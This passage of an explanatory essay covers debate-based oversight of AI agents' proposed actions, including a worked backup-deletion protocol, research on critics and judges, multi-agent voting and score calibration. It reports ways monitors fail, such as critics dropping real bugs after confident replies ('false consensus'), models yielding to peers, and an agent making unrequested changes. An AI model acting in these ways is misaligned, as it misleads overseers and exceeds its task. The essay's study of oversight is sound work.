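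With three rounds of debate, the small model came close to GPT-4o at 46% of the price, but a single GPT-4o reviewer still had slightly better agreement with the human labels. The experiment leaves open whether debate would have improved GPT-4o too. GPT-4o may also have had a small advantage, because its scores helped decide which human labels got a second check. A label was less likely to get one if GPT-4o had made the same mistake as the first annotator.

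The system judges responses, not actions, so the evidence it needs is already on the page, which is rarely true of a delete command.

Lin and colleagues fix the safety aspects in advance because small models drift off the subject in long exchanges. Leaving these aspects out lowered kappa only from 0.733 to 0.724, so a shared checklist helps but does not explain most of the gain.

The debate between challenger and defender ends early if it leads to an immediate verdict, if both sides name the same risk level, or if a new turn largely repeats an old one. Software can detect repetition by comparing the texts. Agreement is harder to interpret, since one side may have given up without good reason. If missing a bad action is worse than blocking a good one, a developer might let agreement end the debate only when both sides want to stop the action, and send everything else to the judge.

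### Separating the facts from the argument

Wahi's proposed code judge has an examiner, an advocate, a challenger and an adjudicator. It controls the facts the two sides argue from more tightly than Lin and colleagues' system does. The examiner first lists which resources the code acquires and releases, where the code passes on or discards errors, and what the tests cover. The examiner may not comment on quality, because a model that has already reached a verdict tends to collect facts that support it. The advocate then argues for the highest score the examiner's record allows, and the challenger argues for a low one.

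The challenger has no say in how much a defect matters. If it finds a critical resource leak and the adjudicator confirms it against the record, the code's robustness score can't exceed 2 out of 5, however well the advocate argues. Such caps exist because Wahi saw an ordinary judge give 4 out of 5 to a library that contained production passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge's review described the error handling as defensive. Telling the judge to look more carefully would not have helped, because it had detected the defect but classified it as a strength.

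An equivalent rule for actions might set the risk score to at least 0.9 once the judge confirms that a command would delete the only copy of some data.

This design is untested, and one of Wahi's results gives developers reason for caution. Before proposing it, Wahi twice added caps to a single judge's instructions, but exact agreement with the reference scores never rose above its starting 46.3%. Written caps are still instructions that a model may not follow, so they would be more reliable if ordinary software applied them after the judge had confirmed the finding.

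The adjudicator must also write its reasons before its scores, and Wahi did measure the effect of this order on a single judge. With the same scoring rules, the change raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%. Across 54 code repositories, that is five more exact matches, or three more than the original instructions achieved. A model rather than a person supplied the reference scores for 39 of the repositories. The evidence is thin, but the change takes almost no effort.

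A separate examiner also creates a single point of failure. If the examiner lists only the folder that the agent wants to delete, neither side will learn that the newer backups depend on that folder. So the challenger should be able to ask for more facts.

### What counts as evidence

Neither a good record nor a fair judge helps if one side can win by sounding confident. Qiu and Gill ran into this problem with Adversarial Review, which has a reviewer and a critic but no judge. The reviewer looks for bugs in an agent's code. The critic checks whether those bugs are real, as a defender would, and also looks for bugs the reviewer missed. They exchange comments until they agree or reach five rounds, and the code stays frozen during the exchange.

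If the reviewer finds nothing at first and the critic agrees at once, the agent's code passes. Otherwise the agent edits the code and the review starts again. The next table gives the results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with hidden tests.

| Method | Problems solved, of 105 | Hard problems solved, of 57 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | 35 |
| The model criticises its own code | 77% | 35 |
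| One reviewer | 77% | 36 |
| Two independent reviewers | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 87% | 43 |

MARS uses three independent reviewers and a fourth that combines their comments. Qiu and Gill report 85% and 43 hard problems for MARS elsewhere in their paper, but the figures in the table are consistent with the five-point lead they claim over it.

Adversarial Review leads the single-reviewer method by about ten problems. Some of that lead may not come from the critic, because the single-reviewer method allowed only one edit, while Adversarial Review kept returning the code for correction. A fairer test would give the single reviewer the same number of attempts.

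The result was reversed on a second benchmark, SWE-PRBench, which contains 100 real code changes. A model scores each review by how well its comments match the human reviewer's. The agent doesn't edit anything, so the score reflects only the exchange between reviewer and critic. Adversarial Review had an F1 of 0.457, lower than a single reviewer (0.495), MARS (0.501) and two independent reviewers (0.503).

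Qiu and Gill examined two of the failures. In one, the reviewer approved the code, but the critic pointed out a real bug, which the researchers confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, and the critic gave in. The final review left out the bug, although MARS, whose reviewers never talk to each other, caught it. In the other case, the reviewer listed one real bug and a few doubtful ones, and the critic accepted them all and added another guess. Qiu and Gill call this *false consensus* because the two models agreed to satisfy the procedure, not because the evidence supported their conclusion.

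Other experiments suggest that a model's agreement can be shallow. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted peers repeated a wrong answer until some models adopted it, but the models' internal activity still represented the fact that leads to the correct answer. This is a reason to record each role's opinion before it reads anyone else's, although the result does not show that the models believed that fact, and the scripted peers were less realistic than a debate.

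Qiu and Gill's remedy was to give the critic three possible verdicts:

- It agrees with the review.
- It disagrees and cites code that contradicts a reported bug. The reviewer must then correct or drop that report.
- It has a concern but no code to cite. The reviewer must then find code that confirms the bug or code that refutes it.

With this rule, F1 rose to 0.533, the best result of any method they tried. But they wrote the rule after studying failures on this benchmark, scored it on the same 100 changes, and report no test on new ones. The new prompts also told the reviewer to keep all its findings when the critic agreed, and they made no comparable revision to the single reviewer. The increase is encouraging, but it is unclear how much of it comes from citing evidence and how much of it would hold on other code.

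The third verdict is the most useful for reviewing actions, because it lets the judge respond to a doubt by asking for a fact. In code review, the relevant code is usually available to check. With actions, nobody may be able to find out in time whether, for example, a backup exists in another building. The rule for actions therefore needs a further outcome, in which the judge asks a person if a serious concern about something irreversible stays unresolved.

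A citation also has to be relevant. In the backup case, the defender can prove that staff may delete old backups by quoting the retention rule accurately, but the rule isn't evidence that the newer backups will still work.

Qiu and Gill also tested the original version, without the evidence rule, on 500 real software issues. With review, the agent fixed 75.2% of them, compared with 71.6% without it, and used about 4.5 times as many tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge). They did not test a single reviewer on these issues. In one failure, the reviewer raised the possibility that a user might call a certain function separately. The critic didn't object that this was outside the task, so the agent made changes nobody had asked for, and the fix failed its tests. A challenger's objections should concern only the proposed action and its effects.

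### The backup deletion under one protocol

The following protocol combines these choices. It is an untested example, written for actions that are hard to undo.

1. The software holds the command. An examiner, a model with read-only access, builds a numbered record containing the user's request, the relevant rules, the exact command and the state of whatever the command would affect. It gives no opinion.
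2. The judge reads the record and gives a first risk score, which neither side sees.
3. The challenger reads the record in a fresh session and raises up to three objections, or reports that it has none. It supports each objection with an entry in the record, or marks it as a concern and names the fact that would settle it.
4. The defender, also in a fresh session, answers or concedes each objection. Its claims need the same support.
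5. The examiner looks up the facts that would settle any concerns. If it finds something, each side may reply once.
6. A new session of the judge, without the first score, reads the record and the exchange. It writes its reasons, then a risk score, then its verdict: allow, block or escalate. If a serious concern remains open, it escalates. If any step crashes, the software blocks the command.

Suppose the examiner's record for the backup deletion has five entries. The first three are the request to free space, the 90-day retention rule and the delete command. Entry 4 lists the folder, which holds one full backup, 97 days old, and the six incremental backups that followed it. Entry 5 lists the current backup directory, which has 90 daily incremental backups and no full one. The judge's first risk score is 0.3, because the user wants space and the rule permits the deletion.

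The challenger cites entries 4 and 5 to show that the newer backups depend on the full backup in the folder. The defender cites the request and the retention rule, and concedes that entry 5 shows no full backup. It adds that the company probably keeps another copy off-site.

Nothing in the record supports that last claim, so it counts as a concern. The examiner tries to list the off-site storage, but the agent's account has no permission to read it. Neither side gets another turn, because there is no new fact to discuss. If the protocol had required the two sides to agree, the challenger might have withdrawn at this point, as Qiu and Gill's critic did.

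The judge raises the risk score to 0.9 and escalates. It asks the user whether a full backup exists anywhere outside the folder, rather than asking them to approve a delete command. Not counting the examiner's work, the review has taken four model calls, compared with one for a single reviewer.

The user checks and finds no other copy. She tells the agent to write a new full backup to a different disk, test that it restores, and only then delete the folder. When the agent proposes the same deletion command again, the record has changed, so the review restarts from the first step.

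## When an opposing critic makes the judge more accurate

In the invented backup example, the judge raised its risk score because the challenger pointed out a dependency the judge had missed at first. The experiments on whether a critic regularly helps a judge in this way use reading questions, programming problems, logic puzzles and mathematics, but not agents' proposed actions. Their results vary widely, and much of the variation comes from what the judge could already see or work out without a critic.

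### The argument for opposing sides

The theoretical case for an opposing critic has three premises: opponents have a reason to look for each other's errors, a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, and the judge can recognise when a claim has been shown to be false.

Economists made a version of this argument long before anyone applied it to language models. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986) studied a decision-maker who depends on people with a stake in the outcome. These people can withhold facts but can't falsify them, like a car seller who may keep quiet about an accident but can't forge a clean record. A shrewd buyer assumes the worst about anything the seller leaves out, which pushes the seller to disclose it. Competition among interested parties can give a less shrewd buyer the same protection if, for every wrong decision,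 someone prefers the right one and has the facts to prove it.

In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked why anyone would bother to collect those facts. Suppose an employer can reward an investigator only for the decision that results, not for the work. An investigator who has found strong evidence for one side has little reason to look for evidence on the other, because the two findings would cancel out and leave the decision as it would have been without either. Two advocates avoid this problem because each gains by finding evidence for their own side.

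Irving and colleagues give an example in which exposing a lie provably takes little work. Suppose a debater claims there are 78,499 prime numbers below one million, which is one too many. The judge can't count them all, but the debater must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range. These two counts have to add up to the total, so at least one of them is false. The opponent points to a false one, and the debater then has to do the same for that half, and so on. After about twenty halvings a single number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

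The same method can settle a dispute about what a long computation will produce by narrowing the dispute to one step that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues note that this works only if the computation is deterministic. A script that renames files in an idle folder is close to deterministic, but a change to a live service with thousands of users isn't, so two honest experts could disagree about the outcome without either making a false statement about any single step.

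### Where the argument can fail

The parties in the economic models gain something by winning. A language model prompted to object to an action has no such incentive unless it has also been trained to win. Other training may make it tend to agree. In Qiu and Gill's code reviews, for example, a critic withdrew its objection to a real bug after a confident reply. The challenger also needs access to the facts, or it will find nothing however hard it tries.

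Exposing a false claim is easy only when someone can find the flaw. An argument can have a hundred plausible steps and a mistake in one of them that the honest side can't locate, so it can only say that something must be wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed prover-estimator debate to reduce this problem, which researchers call the obfuscated-arguments problem. In action review, a defender might explain a 2,000-line database migration that neither the judge nor the challenger can fully check. The sensible verdict is to escalate, because the lack of a specific objection is weak evidence that the migration is safe.

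The judge may also fail to recognise when a critic has exposed a flaw, or may decide too soon that one has been exposed. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with two debaters who recommend holiday destinations. One proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which looks better because it is warmer. The first debater replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look better. The second then points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure enough to stop at any of these points.

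### When the judge lacks the evidence

The first test of debate used pictures of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw only those few pixels. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2% with four pixels and from 59.4% to 88.9% with six. A revealed pixel can't be false, so the debaters could mislead only through their choice of pixels. The experiment therefore tests whether opponents select useful evidence, but not whether a judge can follow an argument.

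*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with people and written arguments. Judges answered difficult questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read. For each question, two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers, one correct and one wrong. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations. The software highlighted genuine quotations so that nobody could invent one. On average, a round revealed at most 1.8% of the story.

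The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one expert. The consultant argued for the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, and could write twice as much per round as each debater, so the judge had the same amount to read per round. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter.

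Judges decided for themselves when to stop, under a scoring rule that charged them for delay:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Raising p from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the score, enough to offset the penalty for three more rounds. Even so, the judge stopped too early in 33% of the mistaken debate verdicts, either after one round or right after changing sides. Stopping too early is also the danger in the holiday example. In 46% of the mistakes, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

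In 52% of consultancy's errors, by contrast, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. As they become more skilled, debaters should make fewer of the mistakes that spoil debates, while consultants should become more misleading. However, when Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the debater and consultant, they found no difference between the two formats. They suggest that the model may not have argued or deceived well enough, or that their prompts may not have brought out its full ability. Another weakness of the comparison is that they introduced consultancy only partway through collecting the data.

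*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024 that used language models more extensively. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the judge could not see the source text. Kenton and colleagues had weak models judge stronger ones on mathematics, code, logic and questions involving images, and found little or no benefit when the judge had all the information. Debate's advantage on the reading questions also shrank when the judge could read the passage.

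This is probably because a critic can help both by supplying evidence and by finding faults in reasoning. A consultant arguing for a wrong answer won't quote the sentence that refutes it, but an opponent will, and that sentence may be all a judge without the story needs to decide. A judge who has the story can find the sentence without help, so the opponent has to contribute something harder, such as showing why an inference doesn't follow. Elasky and colleagues add that consultancy is an artificially weak comparison when the researchers force the consultant to defend a wrong answer.

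All three roles in the backup deletion protocol read the same record, so the protocol resembles the experiments with smaller gains. The challenger would probably help more when its concerns lead the examiner to a new fact.

### When the judge can see everything

Elasky and colleagues studied judges who saw both the problem and the proposed answer. They used 976 programming problems, with answers checked by hidden tests, and 120 logic puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer, and a second copy of it, the critic, chose whether to agree or disagree with that answer. Both then argued for their positions over two rounds, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct.

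In their version of consultancy, the same proposer defended the same answer without a critic. Nobody had to argue for something they believed to be false, so the comparison is fairer than in the earlier experiments, but the setup is less like three-role review, where the sides are fixed in advance.

The table shows how debate changed the judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself, based on a review of transcripts.

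| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, in points (95% interval) | Judge checked the answer, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% → 31% |
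| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairings substantially. The larger Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, and Elasky and colleagues treat that as the safer estimate. The experiment was large enough to make a gain of more than about three to five points unlikely for the other two pairings, but not to rule out a smaller one.

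Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers that it rejected hardly changed. A challenger that merely made the judge stricter would have led it to reject more correct answers too. If the same result held for proposed actions, the judge would miss fewer bad actions without blocking more good ones.

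The critic's effect depends on which errors the judge makes without it. In a simpler comparison, the judge read either the answer alone or the answer with one opening statement from the critic. The statement reduced the share of wrong answers that Qwen3.5-35B accepted by 35 percentage points and slightly increased the share of correct ones. Claude Opus 4.5, which was too strict without the statement, accepted 33 points more of the correct answers with it, but also 8.5 points more of the wrong ones. If an overly strict judge reviewed irreversible actions, adding a critic could therefore lead it to approve more bad actions even as its overall score improved.

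### A better critic and a judge who checks

The successful pairings differed from the others in two ways. The critic was better than the judge alone at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. With gpt-oss, the critic was slightly worse at this than the judge, and with the smaller Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points better. Both judges also checked less when they had a critic to read. They reported the critic's disagreement as one party's opinion instead of testing it against the problem.

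The gap between how well the strong model checked answers and how well it produced them did not predict whether debate would help. The strong model was better at checking in every pairing, including those where debate didn't help. It solved 60–74% of problems and classified 76–91% of answers correctly. So a model that is good at finding bugs helps only if it finds ones the judge would have missed.

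Since both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment doesn't show which matters more, or whether a good critic would help a judge that doesn't check. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule. The logic puzzles were much harder for the judges than the code was, so general ability may explain part of the pattern. In both domains, a judge can also work out whether an answer is right with enough effort, for example by tracing a program on paper, but it can't work out by reasoning alone whether an old backup will restore.

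Where debate did help, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's. The weaker judge had in effect adopted the stronger model's assessment, so a developer who trusts the stronger model might ask it to review the work directly. Elasky and colleagues' follow-up tests on the code problems allow a comparison between direct review and debate. They kept the answers and arguments the same and changed only the judge or its prompt.

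| What the judge read | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.5-35B, simpler prompt | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-122B, simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.788 |
| Answer and the proposer's defence | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Answer and one critique | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.839 |

Replacing the small judge with the large one, with no critic, raised macro-F1 from 0.661 to 0.801. That is about three-quarters of the improvement that the critique gave the small judge. Adding a critique raised the large judge's score by another 4.6 points, even though the judge and critic were the same model. The critic had different instructions, so some of this gain may come from the prompt. A stronger single reviewer gets most of the benefit, but a weak judge is still useful if the developer can't trust the stronger model to decide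 alone.

The table also shows that a poor prompt can easily make debate look good. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example before deciding. In some of the transcripts the researchers examined, the small judge responded with invented counterexamples, sometimes containing arithmetic mistakes, and overruled a proposer and critic who were both right. Removing these instructions added more than eight points in the two conditions without a critic. But it made gpt-oss-20B worse in every condition, partly because that model more often returned verdicts the software couldn't read. Anyone comparing three-role review with a single reviewer should improve the single reviewer's prompt first.

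Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the benefit of having a critic check the first answer, at least for code. When the judge instead heard from two independent consultants, each defending its own answer, the larger Qwen pair gained 2.1 points, which could be chance, and the smaller pair lost 5.6.

### One critique without a reply

The critic's opening statement provided almost all the benefit. In the three successful pairings, full debate and a single critique led to the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a low-compute review could consist of an answer, one independent critique and a verdict. In reviews of proposed actions, the challenger may therefore be worth including, while the defender and the rebuttals may not be.

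This is in tension with Michael and colleagues' finding that judges often went wrong by stopping early. But the two experiments differ in what a reply could add. Michael and colleagues' judges hadn't read the story, so another round could bring new quotations, whereas the code judges already had everything. In action review, a defender's reply seems most useful when it can introduce a new fact, such as a newer backup on another disk, and least useful when it only argues about facts the judge has already read.

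Debate can also appear to fail because the answer key is wrong. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that after a debate, judges accepted 90% of the answers that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they read the answer alone. The researchers attribute this to flawed tasks. One task was to produce a series whose length matched the number of days in a range, counting both ends. From 1 to 10 January is ten days, and both debaters' programs returned ten values, but the test required nine. An automated check flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. The explanation is plausible, though it comes from the researchers' own study of the failures. A company's rule about deleting backups "after 90 days" could cause a similar problem if the people labelling test cases disagree about whether deletion is allowed on day 90.

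### Debate among equals

The other large group of experiments tests debate as a way for models to solve problems together. The models read one another's answers, revise their own, and then vote. The results are mostly discouraging, but this procedure differs from having a challenger and a defender argue before a judge.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested how much of the benefit of debate comes from discussion and how much from having several answers. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks. On average, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1% alone, 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% when the copies voted on their first answers without debating. The figures for Llama 3.1-8B were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Much of Qwen's advantage from voting came from arithmetic problems, where voting reached 99% and no form of debate exceeded 84%. On medical and common-sense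 questions, debate did slightly better than voting.

Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent puts weights on the possible answers and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. After each round, it adds one unit of weight to an answer for every agent that gave it. Suppose the correct answer has 6 of an agent's 10 units, and the agent then reads five answers that each have a 60% chance of being correct. On average three of them will be, so the expected share becomes

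(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.6

The discussion may move the agent towards the truth or away from it, but on average the agent stays where it was, so the process is called a martingale. Voting does improve accuracy in this case. If there are two possible answers and five agents are each independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time.

The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. An agent that can check reasons should move further towards a correct answer than towards a wrong one, which would raise the expected share of correct answers. Choi and colleagues simulated this by preventing agents from abandoning correct answers. After five rounds of debate, Qwen's average accuracy rose from about 71% to 83%. Nobody could do this in practice, because it requires knowing the answers. But a good critic and a judge who checks its claims may have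 a similar effect by giving correct objections more influence than wrong ones.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that the quality of a reason has little effect on how small models respond to it. They ran teams of ten identical agents for three rounds on difficult mathematics and on university-level multiple-choice questions. In one condition, agents read their peers' reasoning about the same problem. In another, they read reasoning about unrelated problems, and in a third, they only reread and revised their own answer. The table gives the percentage of team answers that were correct.

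| Model and benchmark | One agent, one attempt | Peers' reasoning | Unrelated reasoning | Own answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, multiple choice | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
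| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

For Qwen on mathematics, debate was never better than having agents revise their answers alone, and it used at least twice as many tokens. It does look excellent compared with a single attempt. Reasoning about unrelated problems did at least as well as real discussion in five of the six rows, though that reasoning may have included useful examples of arithmetic.

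The teams often failed to choose the right answer even when one of their agents had given it. On mathematics, at least one Ministral agent gave the correct answer in 53.0% of cases, but the team's vote was correct in only 20.7%. Ministral agents that started with the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses. A judge who could recognise the correct answer would have got many of these cases right. Bertalanič and Fortuna didn't test a judge, and they limit their conclusions to small, identical models without assigned roles.

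Adding more agents of this kind brings little. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares debating models with people pulling a rope, who each pull less hard as the group grows. It describes a group of N as doing the work of Nᵗ members at full strength. For rope pulling, t is 0.55, so eight people pull about as hard as three at full strength. For models, t is 0.01 on the multiple-choice questions, so eight agents contribute hardly more than one, and 0.13 on mathematics, so eight contribute about as much as 1.3.

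Other researchers reached similar conclusions when they gave the methods equal computing budgets. According to the summary in *PACE* (2026), Tran and Kiela found that a single agent matched or beat debate on reasoning problems, and Ferreira and colleagues found that debate often tied with majority voting or did worse across 23 models. Kim and colleagues tested 260 set-ups in which agents used tools. Adding agents helped less as the underlying model improved, and made results worse once the model alone succeeded about 45% of the time.

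By contrast, *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) reports an experiment in which discussion made agents' votes more accurate. Three agents worked on logic puzzles about characters who always lie, always tell the truth or may do either. They first proposed a role for every character, then discussed the characters one at a time, revised their answers and voted. On puzzles with four characters, the share solved by vote rose from 17% before the discussion to 69% after it. With eight characters, it rose from 3% to 36%.

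These gains are much larger than those Choi and colleagues saw, and several features of the experiment may have inflated them. The first vote was a poor baseline, since the average agent had already solved 35% of the four-character puzzles alone. GPT-5, a stronger model than the debaters, broke ties in the final vote. The agents also had many more chances to reason than in their first attempt, and Wu and colleagues didn't test an agent with the same number of steps but no discussion. Still, the puzzles suit debate unusually well, because an agent can test each claim against the other characters' statements.

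Not all the agents used those checks. When most of the group started with the wrong role for a character, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected its own answer 34% of the time. In one of the teams, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time. This is another reason to record each model's opinion before it reads the others'. An objection is also worth checking against the record even when every other model has approved the action.

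## What a verdict and a change in the score tell you

In the backup example, the judge's risk score rose from 0.3 to 0.9 between its first reading of the record and its verdict. How much that rise should count against the deletion depends on how the judge produces its scores and how often actions with similar scores have turned out to be bad. The relevant experiments come from philosophical debates, forecasting, factual questions and the grading of text. None measured scores for actions an agent was waiting to take.

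### How a debate becomes a verdict

Tommaso Giovannelli and Griffin Kent spell out each step of the scoring in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*. Their system, CHAL, stages debates on questions without an agreed answer, such as whether free will exists. After each challenge and reply, the judge gives the challenger a logic score L_c and an ethics score E_c, and gives the defender L_d and E_d, all between 0 and 1. It combines them using weights w_L and w_E, which add up to 1:

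c = w_L × L_c + w_E × E_c

d = w_L × L_d + w_E × E_d

The judge upholds the challenge if c − d is at least a threshold τ, and upholds the reply if d − c is at least τ. Otherwise, the challenge is unresolved.

The formula works for other criteria too. Suppose the judge in the backup review scores each side on data safety and on authority (how well that side shows what the user permitted). The challenger gets 0.9 for data safety and 0.3 for authority, and the defender gets 0.5 for data safety and 0.9 for authority. The threshold is 0.15, the margin the judge applies in a CHAL transcript.

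| Weights (data safety / authority) | Challenger | Defender | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.54 | Challenge upheld |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.62 | Unresolved |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.78 | Reply upheld |

The arguments and the four scores are the same in every row, so the developer's choice of weights decides the case.

Giovannelli and Kent saw a similar effect when they changed the weights in debates about free will. One debater accepted only empirical evidence, and the other also accepted faith. Each row below covers ten debates that started from the same opening positions.

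| Weights | Challenges upheld | Replies upheld | Unresolved | Debates won by the empiricist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 58.6% | 33.5% | 7.8% | 8 of 10 |
| Equal | 63.7% | 24.5% | 11.8% | 10 of 10 |
| Ethics only | 13.5% | 13.3% | 73.2% | 2 of 10 |

The judge in the last row scored only ethics, but both sides argued mostly about logic, so it had little basis for choosing between them. The high share of unresolved exchanges therefore doesn't mean that the two sides were evenly matched. A judge in action review could have the same problem if it scores the agent's authority to act while the two sides argue about whether anyone can recover the data.

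You also can't always tell from a verdict which point decided the debate. In one debate with equal weights, the challenger objected that brain signals which predict a decision need not cause it. The defender cited experiments in which stimulating the brain changed people's decisions. The judge wrote that this answered the objection, but still upheld the challenge, by 0.8 to 0.5, because the defender's position did worse on ethics. Anyone who read only the verdict would think the objection about causation had succeeded, so the separate scores are worth logging.

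None of these numbers is the probability that something is true. A challenger's score of 0.8 means that it argued well. CHAL also gives each claim a strength, which Giovannelli and Kent interpret as a degree of belief, and adds 0.02 whenever the claim survives a challenge, up to 0.15 above its starting value. The increase doesn't depend on how serious the challenge was, so eight weak objections can raise a claim's strength to the limit. For proposed actions, it is simpler to ask the judge for the probability that the action should not go ahead, and then check its answers against outcomes.

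### What a score change implies

If the risk score is a probability, Bayes' rule gives a precise meaning to a change in it. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that the action is bad divided by the probability that it is acceptable:

odds after the debate = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of this transcript if the action is bad, divided by its probability if the action is acceptable. A score of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43, and a score of 0.70 to odds of 2.33. A judge who moves from 0.30 to 0.70 is therefore treating the transcript as 2.33 / 0.43 = 5.4 times as probable if the action is bad as if it is acceptable.

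| Score before → after | Change | Odds before → after | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 → 0.70 | +0.40 | 0.43 → 2.33 | 5.4 |
| 0.30 → 0.90 | +0.60 | 0.43 → 9.00 | 21 |
| 0.01 → 0.05 | +0.04 | 0.010 → 0.053 | 5.2 |
| 0.50 → 0.54 | +0.04 | 1.00 → 1.17 | 1.2 |

Moving the score from 0.01 to 0.05 takes almost as much evidence as moving it from 0.30 to 0.70. The right score also depends on the starting point. If only 1% of an agent's actions are bad and nothing else distinguishes this one, a transcript with a likelihood ratio of 5.4 justifies a score of about 0.05, not 0.70.

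Whether the transcript justifies such a ratio depends on what the challenger writes about acceptable actions. A challenger told to always object will object to good and bad actions alike, so the presence of an objection has a ratio of 1 and should not change the score. An objection is evidence only to the extent that its content differs between good and bad actions.

Suppose 30% of the actions under review are bad, and the judge gives each one a starting score of 0.30. The challenger objects to every action. It can support its objection with an entry in the record for 60% of the bad actions and 5% of the acceptable ones. For the rest, it offers only a general worry.

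| What the challenger offers | Share of bad actions | Share of acceptable actions | Likelihood ratio | Justified score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection with a supporting entry | 60% | 5% | 12 | 0.84 |
| General worry only | 40% | 95% | 0.42 | 0.15 |

This challenger usually finds support for its objections when an action is bad, so an unsupported objection should lower the risk score. A judge that raises the score after every objection moves it the wrong way in these cases. A developer can estimate how often the challenger makes supported and unsupported objections to good and bad actions by running it on actions with known labels.

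### The drift test

One check on a judge's scores needs no labels. Scores are calibrated if, among all the actions that receive a score of 0.3, 30% really are bad, and the same holds for every other score. Write s for the score and y for the label, where y is 1 for a bad action and 0 for an acceptable one. Calibration means that the average of y among actions with score s is s:

E[y | s] = s

Averaging both sides over all actions gives

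E[s] = E[y]

and E[y] is simply the share of bad actions. The same reasoning applies to the scores after the debate, s′. The debate doesn't change which actions are bad, so if both sets of scores are calibrated,

E[s] = E[s′] = share of bad actions

If the average score shifts systematically after the debate, the scores from before it, after it or both must be miscalibrated. Suppose that over 1,000 actions the average is 0.12 before the debate and 0.21 after it. The debate may have made the judge too suspicious, or it may have exposed dangers that the judge missed on the first reading. You need labels to tell which happened. The later average is about right if 20% of the actions were bad, and the earlier one is if 11% were.

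Chance can also shift the average. The standard error of the average change is the standard deviation of the individual changes divided by the square root of the number of actions. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the standard error is 0.035 for 50 actions and 0.008 for 1,000. An average rise of 0.05 could easily be due to chance with 50 actions, but not with 1,000. The sample must include every reviewed action, because leaving out debates that ended early could itself shift the average.

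A judge can pass the test perfectly and still be useless. This happens if the judge gives every action the same score, equal to the share of bad actions, because the scores then don't distinguish bad actions from acceptable ones. Debate can also change individual scores without changing the overall average. In the invented example above, the average score for bad actions rises from 0.30 to 0.56 and the average for acceptable actions falls from 0.30 to 0.19, while the overall average stays at 0.30.

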